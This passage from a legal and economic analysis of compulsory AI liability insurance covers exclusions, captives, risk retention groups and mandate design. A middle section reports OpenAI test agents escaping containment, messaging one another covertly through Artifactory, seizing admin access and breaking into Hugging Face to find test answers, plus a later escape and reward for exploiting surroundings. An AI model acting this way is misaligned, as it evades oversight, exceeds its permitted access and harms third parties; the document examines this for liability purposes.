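The best response is probably to regulate developers instead of insurers. Illinois could forbid developers to offer frontier models in the state without proof of insurance that meets its terms, regardless of who sold the policy. Insurers that wanted to sell this coverage would have to add an endorsement (an amendment to the policy) accepting those terms, agree to be sued in Illinois and perhaps keep assets in the United States. Someone might still challenge the rule as indirectly regulating surplus-lines insurance, but a rule about who may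 offer a dangerous product is easier to defend than one about another state's insurance contracts.

### Risk retention groups

In *Wadsworth v. Allied Professionals Ins* (2014), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that New York could not apply one of its insurance requirements to an Arizona risk retention group, a liability insurer that businesses in the same industry own and use to insure themselves. New York requires liability policies to let a victim sue the insurer if a judgment remains unpaid 30 days after the victim has served notice of it. The group insured a New York chiropractor who touched Renata Wadsworth sexually without her consent in 2005. He pleaded guilty to assault and did not pay the $101,175 civil judgment she won against him.

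Congress created this exemption in the 1980s, after many businesses found they could not buy liability insurance. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability Risk Retention* chapter, the state that charters a group regulates it, and other states may not regulate its operation "directly or indirectly", with limited exceptions. The Second Circuit reasoned that a group could not operate efficiently across the country if every state could dictate its policy terms. New York's highest court later ruled similarly, deciding six to one that the state's deadline for insurers to refuse a claim did not bind out-of-state groups, according to Barclay Damon's *NYS Court of Appeals Issues Decision on Out-of-State Risk Retention Groups*.

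AI developers could form a risk retention group in a permissive state and exclude gross negligence from its policies. The industry-owned mutual that Trout recommends could be such a group, so states might have the least power over the policies of the insurer best placed to monitor developers. Federal law bars a group from providing cover that the state law governing the policy prohibits, so a state can stop it from insuring punitive damages. But states other than the one where it formed generally cannot make it cover gross negligence.

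A state can use a licensing requirement to stop insurers from excluding gross negligence. If it requires proof of financial responsibility before granting a licence or permit, it may decide which kinds of insurance count, and may accept or reject cover from risk retention groups and surplus-lines insurers. It must not discriminate against risk retention groups, so it should demand the same terms from every insurer. This is a strong reason to attach an insurance mandate to a licence, because a state that simply ordered developers to carry insurance might not have this power. Congress could also help by making risk retention groups follow each state's rules on required AI cover, as it did for motor insurance.

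States cannot require risk retention groups to join the guaranty funds that pay when an insurer fails. A compensation fund for gross negligence would instead pay when a solvent insurer's policy excludes the claim, but a group might still resist contributing. Charging the developers directly would avoid that dispute.

### Captives and reinsurance

A captive can offer any terms its owner and home regulator accept, so a developer could have its captive exclude gross negligence. A captive that followed the developer's wishes might instead cover everything but have too little money to pay claims. A state could insist that a licensed insurer issue the policy on the required terms before it accepts a captive's cover. That insurer would owe victims the money even if it passed most of the risk to the captive.

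The licensed insurer would pass on the risk through reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, and the ban might not apply to that contract. The U.S. Code generally prevents a state from rewriting a reinsurance contract if the insurer buying it is based in another state. Suppose the licensed insurer must cover gross negligence but its reinsurance excludes it. If the patients win their $260 million, the insurer pays $200 million and gets nothing back from its reinsurer. A cautious insurer would anticipate this and offer a lower limit, charge more or decline to sell the policy.

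### Exclusions under another name

An insurer that may not exclude gross negligence can ask for promises that a grossly negligent company is likely to break. In a warranty, the policyholder promises that something is true or that it will do something, and breaking the promise can cost it its cover. An AI policy might contain this one:

> The policyholder warrants that it will investigate every failed safety test and correct the cause before releasing a model.

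The clause does not mention negligence, but the developer in the hospital case would have broken it. The clause could be worse for the patients than the original exclusion, because even a careful team would break it by misunderstanding a test result.

In English law, a policy condition can take the place of an exclusion. Many liability policies require the policyholder to take reasonable precautions. If courts read this literally, the policy would fail whenever the policyholder was negligent, which is usually when it needs liability insurance. In *Fraser v Furman* (1967), the Court of Appeal held that a policyholder breaches such a condition only by being reckless. Negligence therefore stays covered, but the condition works much like an exclusion for recklessness. The Insurance Act 2015 limits an insurer's right to rely on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss. That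 limit would not help a developer that ignored a failed safety test, because ignoring the test can increase the risk.

Notice conditions can have the same effect. A policy might require the developer to report, within 30 days, any test result that could lead to a claim. If a result sits unread in a shared folder past the deadline, the insurer might refuse to pay because the notice was late. An insurer could also ask on the application form whether the developer knows of any unresolved safety problems, then try to cancel the policy after an accident if the answer was wrong.

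New York softens notice conditions by letting the injured person notify the insurer, and as the Second Circuit notes, courts judge the victim's delay more leniently than the policyholder's. A compulsory AI policy would need broader protection, with a clause along these lines:

> No breach of a warranty, condition or duty to give information reduces what the insurer owes an injured person, whether the breach happened before or after the accident.

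A legislature should not ban the conditions themselves. A good insurer ought to require developers to investigate failed tests, and requiring developers to report them would let the insurer learn of problems while there was still time to act. The insurer could enforce these duties by raising the premium, suspending cover for future releases after notifying the regulator, or seeking repayment from the developer.

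### Making insurers sell the policy

A state can void a gross negligence exclusion, but it can't easily make insurers sell policies without one. CSIS observes that state regulators don't generally direct which risks insurers take on, and reports that specialist AI policies have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. If a law demanded $200 million of cover with no gross negligence exclusion, insurers could stay out of the market or set a price no developer would pay.

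States have some ways to put pressure on insurers. Many require every company that sells car insurance in the state to cover a share of the drivers no insurer wants. Insurers accept this because ordinary drivers are profitable and each unwanted driver adds little risk. Frontier AI has no large group of ordinary customers to balance the dangerous ones, and an insurer might leave the state rather than accept a share of a possible $200 million loss.

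After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers began excluding terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which voided many of those exclusions and required insurers to offer the cover, but also committed the federal government to pay most of the insured losses from a very large attack. Insurers could still charge for the cover, and in most cases businesses could decline it. If a legislature banned the gross negligence exclusion without sharing the risk, there might be no insurer willing to sell a compliant policy. The legislature would then have to suspend the insurance requirement, accept some other proof that developers could pay claims, or stop them from releasing models.

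## What would a gross negligence exclusion do to victims and to safety incentives?

Banning the exclusion might make AI insurance more expensive or harder to buy, so a legislature should know what the exclusion would do if it were allowed. The effect on victims depends on how often insurers could prove gross negligence and whether the developer could pay without insurance. The effect on safety depends on the developer's wealth and how much the insurer knows about its precautions. In the example below, the same exclusion discourages a poorer developer from taking a precaution but encourages a richer one to take it.

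### How often would the exclusion matter?

Courts have issued too few judgments against AI developers to estimate how often they would find gross negligence, but the accusation is already common. Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, reports that the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, describes a nonprofit's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of its AI agents were out of control. California sued in November 2026 and also alleges that the company knew of the danger. These suits show how often the question will come up, but they don't show how courts will rule, because plaintiffs have every reason to allege the worst.

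An exclusion can reduce what victims receive even if no court finds gross negligence, because most lawsuits settle. Suppose the patients in the hospital case and the developer's insurer both think the insurer has a 50% chance of proving gross negligence. The insurer then expects to pay $100 million of its $200 million limit if the case goes to trial, so it has little reason to offer much more than that to settle. If the patients refused, they would risk getting only the developer's $60 million.

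### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows what evidence a court might have to weigh. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which can act on a computer by themselves, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated computers, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

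OpenAI had several warnings. In May its agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a program meant only to supply them with software packages. Late that month an internal team saw an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using Artifactory to move through the network, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. It took the program offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

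A claimant, or an insurer relying on an exclusion, would probably focus on the restart. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could take over part of its research systems, and two days later it put similar agents back to work with safeguards still reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company had not yet understood what the message board and internet access meant for containment. OpenAI also failed to notice the intrusion while it was happening. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) points out that nearly a week passed before OpenAI realised it was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.

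Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. This is weaker evidence of gross negligence, because OpenAI identified the pattern in its investigation afterwards. It suggests a flaw in the training but doesn't show that anyone ignored a warning.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has tested these allegations.

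OpenAI has a serious defence. It isolated the agents, investigated both alerts, closed the route they had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The agents then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what the other team had seen in May, or at least did not grasp its significance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". It can also argue that developers have to test dangerous abilities before release, and that leaving every safeguard on would have made the results misleading.

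Hugging Face's chief executive said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That helps OpenAI against an accusation of deliberate harm, but not against one of gross negligence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks that, under British computer crime law, intent appears to be absent, but that the position is less clear if the complaint is about negligence or recklessness in designing and containing the system.

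An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta did disclose that their models had hacked real systems during tests. If the leading developers all made similar mistakes, it is harder to call OpenAI's conduct an extreme departure from the ordinary standard. But common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

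Different facts in this record matter under each state's test of gross negligence. In California, a claimant could argue that restarting so soon was an extreme departure from reasonable care, regardless of what the leaders knew. In New York, OpenAI could distinguish itself from the security companies in the bank burglary case, which allegedly knew of malfunctions for weeks and did not investigate. The claimant would answer that nobody acted properly on what the team saw in May. In Texas, the claimant would have to show that the company was actually aware of an extreme risk. The leaders' ignorance would help OpenAI there, but in California it could count against the company as evidence that warnings did not reach the people who needed them.

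Some facts that would decide the matter are not public, such as why the staff on call thought the test could safely continue and whether anyone objected to the restart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, but the investigators were studying the agents, not whether the company was legally at fault.

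California's case would not test an exclusion very well. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state is seeking an injunction, an order to end the alleged public nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Liability insurance would generally not cover such penalties anyway. A damages claim from a company the agents had broken into would be a better test.

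### How warnings become evidence of knowledge

Accident victims normally can't see a developer's internal documents, but a lawsuit can force the developer to hand them over. A dated test report shows that someone knew of the danger before the accident, and its recipient list shows who. This is why, soon after the intrusion, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) also issued a subpoena while investigating what he called the company's "complete lack of oversight".

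A published safety policy also helps a claimant by showing that the developer had identified a danger and decided which precautions were adequate. If the developer then skipped those precautions, the policy is evidence of what a careful company would have done. American courts often accept such policies as evidence without treating them as the legal standard. If the policies did set the standard, a developer that promised more than the law required could be worse off than one that promised nothing.

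The California Attorney General uses OpenAI's public statements in this way. The complaint presents the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as proof that it understood the danger. It says OpenAI misled the public during that time with assurances that it monitored its models and tested them securely.

General warnings are weaker evidence than specific ones. Common Dreams cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors its models could "resist shutdown". That shows the company was aware of a broad danger, but not that anyone there knew a particular model was likely to resist shutdown. The executive in the hospital case did have that kind of specific knowledge after reading about the three bad runs.

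Incidents add to this record. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours. The September escape doesn't show what the company knew in July, but after a later accident, a claimant could use both incidents to show that OpenAI knew its containment might fail. American evidence rules generally stop claimants from proving negligence by pointing to repairs made after an accident, but the developer still knows what it learned from the accident.

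An exclusion makes written warnings riskier for the developer, because it could lose its insurance cover as well as the lawsuit if a memo proves gross negligence. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI published a framework in September promising to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI's policy excluded gross negligence, each disclosure might give its insurer a reason to refuse a later claim, so the company's lawyers would probably advise it to disclose less.

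An insurer with a gross negligence exclusion, however, might want evidence of negligence to exist, unlike the cyber insurers whose lawyers kept investigators' findings from policyholders. It could therefore require the developer to keep complete logs as a condition of cover. Whether the developer then wrote down more warnings would depend on how well the insurer could enforce that condition.

### A precaution that is worth its cost

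Suppose a developer can spend $30 million a year on a precaution, such as better isolation for its tests, that cuts the annual chance of an accident causing $40 billion of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents $40 million of harm in an average year (0.1% of $40 billion), so it is worth taking.

The law requires the developer to buy $25 billion of liability cover. After an accident, a court finds gross negligence 60% of the time if the developer skipped the precaution, and never if the developer took it. The developer is liable for the whole $40 billion either way. For simplicity, the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims, the policy has no retention, and the developer cares only about its average yearly cost. These figures are invented, and $25 billion is far more than insurers now offer for AI.

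The first case is a developer with $10 billion and an insurer that can see whether it takes the precaution. Without an exclusion, a developer that skips the precaution pays a premium of $50 million (0.2% of $25 billion). An accident would also cost it its entire $10 billion, an expected loss of $20 million a year. The precaution costs $30 million and halves both amounts, saving $35 million, so the developer takes it.

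| $10 billion developer, informed insurer | Premium | Developer's own expected loss | Precaution | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exclusion, precaution skipped | $50m | $20m | $0 | $70m |
| No exclusion, precaution taken | $25m | $10m | $30m | $65m |
| Exclusion, precaution skipped | $20m | $20m | $0 | $40m |
| Exclusion, precaution taken | $25m | $10m | $30m | $65m |

An exclusion lowers a careless developer's premium from $50 million to $20 million, because the insurer now expects to pay in only 40% of the accidents that follow a skipped precaution. The developer's own expected loss stays at $20 million, because it loses everything whether or not the insurer pays. Skipping the precaution therefore costs the developer $40 million a year instead of $70 million. Taking it still costs $65 million, so the exclusion removes the developer's financial reason to be careful.

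In this example, the careless developer pays less for insurance than the careful one. A real insurer might refuse to cover the careless developer, but the exclusion gives it less reason to refuse, because its expected claims are $20 million a year if the developer is careless and $25 million if it is careful.

The result is different for a developer that has $100 billion and an insurer that cannot see what precautions the developer takes. The insurer has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer takes precautions, so the premium doesn't affect the developer's choice and the table leaves it out.

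| $100 billion developer, uninformed insurer | Developer's own expected loss | Precaution | Total before premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exclusion, precaution skipped | $30m | $0 | $30m |
| No exclusion, precaution taken | $15m | $30m | $45m |
| Exclusion, precaution skipped | $60m | $0 | $60m |
| Exclusion, precaution taken | $15m | $30m | $45m |

Without an exclusion, an accident costs this developer the $15 billion that the policy does not cover. Skipping the precaution costs it $30 million a year (0.2% of $15 billion), while taking it costs $45 million. The developer skips the precaution because most of the benefit would go to the insurer. With the exclusion, the developer loses $15 billion in 40% of accidents and the full $40 billion in the other 60%, an average of $30 billion. Skipping the precaution then costs $60 million a year, so the developer takes it.

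The richer developer may even prefer a policy with the exclusion. Without the exclusion, a sensible insurer would expect the developer to skip the precaution and would charge $50 million, bringing the developer's total cost to $80 million. With the exclusion, the insurer can expect the developer to take the precaution, so it can charge $25 million, bringing the total to $70 million. This is probably the best economic argument for the exclusion.

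The other two combinations show that both conditions matter, because in them the exclusion does not change whether the developer takes this precaution. The poorer developer skips it either way if the insurer cannot see its precautions, and the richer developer takes it either way if the insurer can see its precautions.

The harmful result can also occur when courts find gross negligence less than 60% of the time. The poorer developer stops taking the precaution once the rate rises above 10%, but the richer one starts only above 30%. An exclusion that insurers could rarely enforce might therefore make poorer developers less careful without making richer ones more careful.

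### What the victims receive, and what recourse changes

Victims of an accident caused by the poorer developer are owed $40 billion. They receive $35 billion if the insurer pays and $10 billion if the exclusion applies. The exclusion also leads this developer to skip the precaution, so accidents happen twice as often and victims receive an average of $20 billion per accident. Their average uncompensated losses rise from $5 million to $40 million a year.

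Victims of the richer developer are better off with the exclusion. The developer can pay all $40 billion itself, so victims lose no money if the insurer refuses to pay, and the accident is half as likely.

Giving the insurer a right of recourse that ranks behind the victims' claims can preserve the exclusion's safety incentive without reducing what victims receive. The insurer always pays the victims its $25 billion. If the developer is found grossly negligent, the insurer can reclaim that money only from the assets the developer has left after paying the victims' claims.

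For the poorer developer, recourse works as if there were no exclusion. The victims are still owed $15 billion after the insurer has paid, and they take the developer's entire $10 billion. The insurer recovers nothing, so it has to charge a careless developer the full $50 million, and the developer again saves money by taking the precaution. For the richer developer, recourse works like the exclusion. The insurer can reclaim all $25 billion after the victims have been paid, so being careless costs the developer $60 million a year, compared with $45 million if it takes the precaution.

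| | No exclusion | Exclusion | Recourse after victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion developer, informed insurer: takes the precaution? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chance of an accident each year | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Average payment to victims per accident | $35bn | $20bn | $35bn |
| $100 billion developer, uninformed insurer: takes the precaution? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of an accident each year | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
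| Average payment to victims per accident | $40bn | $40bn | $40bn |

The ranking affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose the insurer's claim for $25 billion ranked equally with the victims' remaining claim for $15 billion. In a gross negligence case, the insurer would get $6.25 billion of the poorer developer's money and the victims would get $3.75 billion. Because the insurer would expect to recover some of its payout, it would charge a careless developer $42.5 million instead of $50 million. The developer's total cost without the precaution would fall to $62.5 million, just below the $65 million it costs to be careful, so the developer would skip the precaution.

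Recourse works less well if the developer's $100 billion is mostly the market value of its shares, which might collapse after an accident. The insurer would then be trying to collect from a developer much like the poorer one. The exclusion would have the same problem, but victims would bear the loss instead of the insurer.

### Why insurers want the exclusion

Trout lists gross negligence exclusions among the tools that insurers use against moral hazard. Such an exclusion appeals to an insurer that knows little about its customers, because after an accident a court can examine documents and witnesses that the insurer never saw when it set the premium. The insurer can then rely on the court's findings instead of inspecting the customer itself.

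The dispute with California suggests how little an insurer might know. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and the allegation is unproven. If it is true, an insurer that relied on public reports would have known of only about a third. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details when subpoenaed, so the company might not have told an insurer much either.

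Insurers can also argue that the exclusion is fair to careful developers, whose premiums would otherwise help pay for the harm caused by reckless ones. With so few customers to share the cost, one reckless developer could ruin an insurer. The exclusion gives every policyholder a reason to follow its own safety rules without the insurer having to write or enforce any.

These arguments are good when the developer can compensate the victims itself, but much weaker when it can't, because the victims then bear the losses from negligence the insurer didn't know about. The insurer can refuse to sell a policy until it has seen the developer's records, and the victims have no similar leverage. Weil expects compulsory insurance to work partly because insurers could hire specialists, keep monitoring developers and reassess the risk before a major new training run. An insurer that can avoid paying for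 gross negligence has less reason to spend money on this work.

An insurer can also preserve the richer developer's incentive by covering less of the loss. With only $10 billion of cover, the richer developer would have to pay $30 billion after an accident. The precaution would then save it $30 million a year, just enough to cover the cost, and nobody would have to prove gross negligence. But if the poorer developer had the same cover, its victims would receive only $20 billion.

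Common Dreams instead suggests making executives personally liable if they override safety findings, and barring their company and its insurers from paying on their behalf. This could deter executives at a company with few assets without reducing what victims receive from its policy. Executives might then make sure nobody showed them the findings, so the law would also have to cover those who avoided asking.

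### When a liability shield meets an exclusion

Some proposals, such as Illinois Senate Bill 3444, would hold developers liable for the largest accidents only if they were reckless or meant to cause harm. Suppose a legislature passed such a limit and also required insurance, but let insurers exclude recklessness. If a developer was negligent or even grossly negligent, but not reckless, it would owe nothing and its insurer would pay nothing. If it was reckless, it would owe damages, but the policy would not cover them. The developer could therefore meet the insurance requirement with a policy that never compensated anyone for those accidents.

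The insurer might still pay lawyers to defend the developer, but as with full immunity, it would have almost no financial reason to make the model safer.

Forbidding insurers to exclude recklessness would close this gap but would not undo the effect of the shield. Suppose a court would find recklessness in 20% of the accidents that follow a skipped precaution. If the policy covers recklessness, the $10 billion developer's victims receive $35 billion in those cases and nothing in the rest, an average of $7 billion. If the policy excludes it, they receive an average of $2 billion. The developer skips the precaution either way, because skipping it costs at most $14 million a year and taking it costs $30 million. The $100 billion developer would skip it too, because its liability averages only $16 million a year before insurance.

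### Punitive damages for near misses

Neither insurers nor developers could pay for the worst AI disasters. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, meaning incidents that do limited harm but could easily have ended in catastrophe. The damages would be large enough to make the developer bear the cost of the risk it took. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify. The harm reported so far is modest, but Weil thinks the intrusion exposed the same containment failures that would lead to the worst disasters.

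Suppose a risky practice has a 0.001% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which averages $10 million a year. A developer with $10 billion would have almost no financial reason to worry about it, because it could lose at most 1% of the $1 trillion. If the practice also has a 2% chance each year of causing a near miss, a $500 million award after each near miss would cost the developer the same $10 million a year on average, and the developer could afford to pay it.

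New York and California would not let an insurer pay the punitive award, while Delaware probably would. Where the law forbids such insurance, the developer must pay the whole award itself. Near misses then cost the insurer very little, so it has less reason to police the practices that cause them. A developer that could not afford the award would again have too little incentive to take care, and this time the insurance requirement would not help.

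A gross negligence exclusion would usually apply in cases where courts award punitive damages, because states that allow them generally require proof of conduct at least as bad as gross negligence. The insurer could then refuse to pay the compensatory damages too. After a near miss, compensatory damages would often be small enough for the developer to pay itself, so the exclusion would do less harm than after a catastrophe.

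American courts might not allow such large awards in any case. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If a near miss caused $5 million of harm, the $500 million award would be 100 times the compensatory damages.

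## How would minimum insurance work for developers?

A law requiring frontier developers to carry insurance would have to specify which companies need it, which harms it covers, how much it must pay and how much of each loss the developer bears. It would also have to say which insurers qualify, when an insurer must reassess a developer, and what happens if the cover lapses. The minimum amount of cover is the hardest decision, because commercial insurers seem willing to cover one developer for a few hundred million dollars at most, while a serious accident could cost billions. A high minimum would therefore also need money from other developers, investors or the government.

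Weil and Trout have each proposed a mandate, and Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, outlines a third version in a working paper.

| | Weil | Trout | Stetler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must insure | Frontier developers | Only the few developers at the very frontier | Frontier developers |
| Which losses | Those that private capital can pay for | Named catastrophic risks | All sizes, in three layers |
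| Who provides the cover | Licensed insurers | A highly rated insurer, ideally a mutual | Private insurers, plus an industry pool for recurring losses |
| Who pays for the largest losses | Other developers and the government | Possibly the government, if it designs the scheme carefully | The government, as reinsurer |

### Which developers, and which harms?

A law could identify frontier developers by the computing power they use for training. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test makes sense for reporting duties but not for insurance, because it would exempt the companies least able to pay damages.

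The duty to insure should begin before a developer releases anything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law that required cover only for released models would have missed the best-known accident so far. Weil's policies would avoid this gap because they cover the whole company rather than a particular model.

Trout would require cover only for specific catastrophic risks. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or widespread failures of AI agents. He contrasts this with a mandate that covers many companies and many everyday harms up to about $100 million. He predicts that insurers would compete to sell that cover but would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. He also expects that most would do little to study the risk, adjusting their prices after claims came in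 instead.

Trout's version has the drawback of leaving out smaller accidents, and "catastrophic" has no settled meaning. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that insurers use the word for losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while people in AI policy often mean harm to a whole society. The $260 million award in the hospital case would be catastrophic in the first sense, but probably not under the Future of Life Institute's model bill. If a mandate used the bill's higher threshold, the developer might have no compulsory cover for the hospital patients.

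### A flat minimum or a scaled one?

Trout suggests a minimum limit of about $2 billion or more. A flat sum is simple and hard to manipulate, but it is the same for a start-up with one model as for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Aviation law scales the minimum to the danger. EU Regulation 785/2004 requires aircraft operators to insure against harm to people and property outside the aircraft, and the minimum cover rises with the aircraft's maximum take-off weight. It runs from about $1 million per accident for aircraft under 500 kilograms to about $1 billion for those of 500 tonnes or more, with eight weight classes in between. Weight is a good measure because it appears on the aircraft's papers and heavier aircraft generally do more damage when they crash.

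No single measure works as well for AI. Training compute is the closest equivalent to take-off weight, because a developer knows it before the model exists. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and a fairly small model could be dangerous if it contained enough information about making pathogens. Revenue and user numbers track everyday harms better, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. Safety evaluations measure danger most directly, but a developer that runs its own evaluations can influence the results.

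A legislature could combine these measures by basing the minimum on compute and revenue, then raising it for poor evaluation results without lowering it for good ones. It should also avoid large jumps in the minimum. The aircraft minimum doubles at 50 tonnes, and an airline can do little about what its aircraft weigh, but a developer could stop a training run just below a similar threshold. A minimum set as a percentage of revenue would rise smoothly. With a rate of 5% and a floor of $100 million, a developer with $40 billion in revenue would need $2 billion of cover, while one with $500 million in revenue would need only the floor.

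### What can developers buy today?

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Trout's $2 billion is 40 times that amount. Developers also hold ordinary business policies, but brokers and insurers told the Journal that AI claims could exceed the limits of those policies.

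Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk, said there was "too little capacity in every aspect of the risk", though he added that this was changing. Capacity is the amount insurers are together willing to put at risk. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Both men's companies would profit from a bigger market, but their account fits the few known purchases. CSIS cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own money.

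Trout's conversations with insurers in 2025 suggested that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance, by comparison, typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit. Trout expected the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

Insurers are cautious partly because a flaw in one model exists in every copy of it, so one fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. An insurer can cover thousands of houses, by contrast, because they rarely all burn down together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded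 that this concentration is the only truly new obstacle to insuring AI. The comparison relies on insurers' public descriptions of their products, not on the contracts, but the reasoning about concentration doesn't depend on policy wording.

A legislature could start with a low limit and raise it as the market grows, much as American nuclear law does. But Trout wants a limit too high for existing insurers to meet, so that developers have to create a new institution. A published schedule could combine these approaches. If the minimum were $300 million in the first year and $2 billion in the fourth, developers could buy cover immediately and would know how long they had to arrange the rest.

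### The retention and the choice of insurer

Weil accepts that insurance improves safety only if policyholders keep bearing part of their losses. A retention reduces moral hazard only if it is large enough for the developer to care about. The $10 million in the hospital case is a sixth of that developer's money, but it would hardly matter to a company with $100 billion. A statute could therefore set the retention as a share of the developer's assets and require the $2 billion of cover to start above it.

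A large retention could leave victims unpaid if the developer becomes insolvent. English rules for solicitors require the insurer to pay the client if the firm fails to pay its retention within 30 days. The insurer then has to recover the money from the firm. A similar rule would give an AI insurer good reason to ask for collateral before selling the policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because the parent company still bears the loss. Trout would not let developers meet the mandate with captives owned by a single developer. He argues that these captives would do nothing about overconfident founders or the race for market share, and that the largest companies would insure themselves, leaving too few customers to support an insurance market for the rest.

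His argument is convincing if the purpose is to have an outsider inspect developers, but less so if the purpose is to pay victims. A captive holding $2 billion that its parent cannot withdraw would pay victims as well as a commercial insurer would, and the developer would have more reason to be careful because its own money would be at stake. A sensible compromise would let a captive cover the retention but require an outside insurer for the rest.

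Trout would also require the outside insurer to have a strong financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. Otherwise developers might choose the cheapest insurer regardless of whether it could pay claims, a problem that has arisen in English solicitors' insurance.

### New assessments and lapsed cover

A year is a long time for an insurance policy to run given the pace of AI development. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold during an annual policy. Weil replies that commercial insurers already handle customers that change during a policy. Workers' compensation insurers base the initial premium on an employer's expected payroll, then adjust it at the end of the year to match the actual payroll.

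Under his proposal, ordinary model updates would stay within the existing policy, but major changes would require a new assessment. He gives three examples:

- a new frontier training run;
- a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it) after previously offering it only through the developer's own servers;
- abilities beyond those the insurer originally evaluated.

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests adding serious containment failures to the list. An insurer with a right to reassess OpenAI could have asked for better isolation before OpenAI restarted its tests.

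A developer might lose its cover because it missed a premium payment, failed an assessment or could not find an insurer willing to renew. The law must then protect people already exposed to its models without letting the developer carry on uninsured. Under German compulsory insurance, a policy that ends generally continues to protect victims until a month after the insurer notifies the authorities. An English law firm that cannot renew its cover has 30 days to find another insurer, then 60 days in which it may only finish existing work. Its last insurer must then cover claims made over the next six years.

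An AI law could copy this sequence. Hospitals would need the grace period to replace a model safely, because switching it off overnight could also hurt patients. During that time the developer could keep running the model for existing customers but could not start new training runs or take on new customers. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, so a developer should have to buy several years of cover before publishing them.

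Stetler hopes his scheme can avoid licensing that depends on predicting which models are dangerous. The scheme could still require a permit whose only condition is proof of insurance. Without some power to stop uninsured developers, a government could only fine them, and a fine would not deter a company close to insolvency.

### A mutual owned by developers

In a mutual, frontier developers would put money into an insurer they jointly owned. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) propose that the mutual enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. All three work for the same AI insurance company. Trout adds that developers could lend the mutual their engineers, which would help with the shortage of expertise at ordinary insurers.

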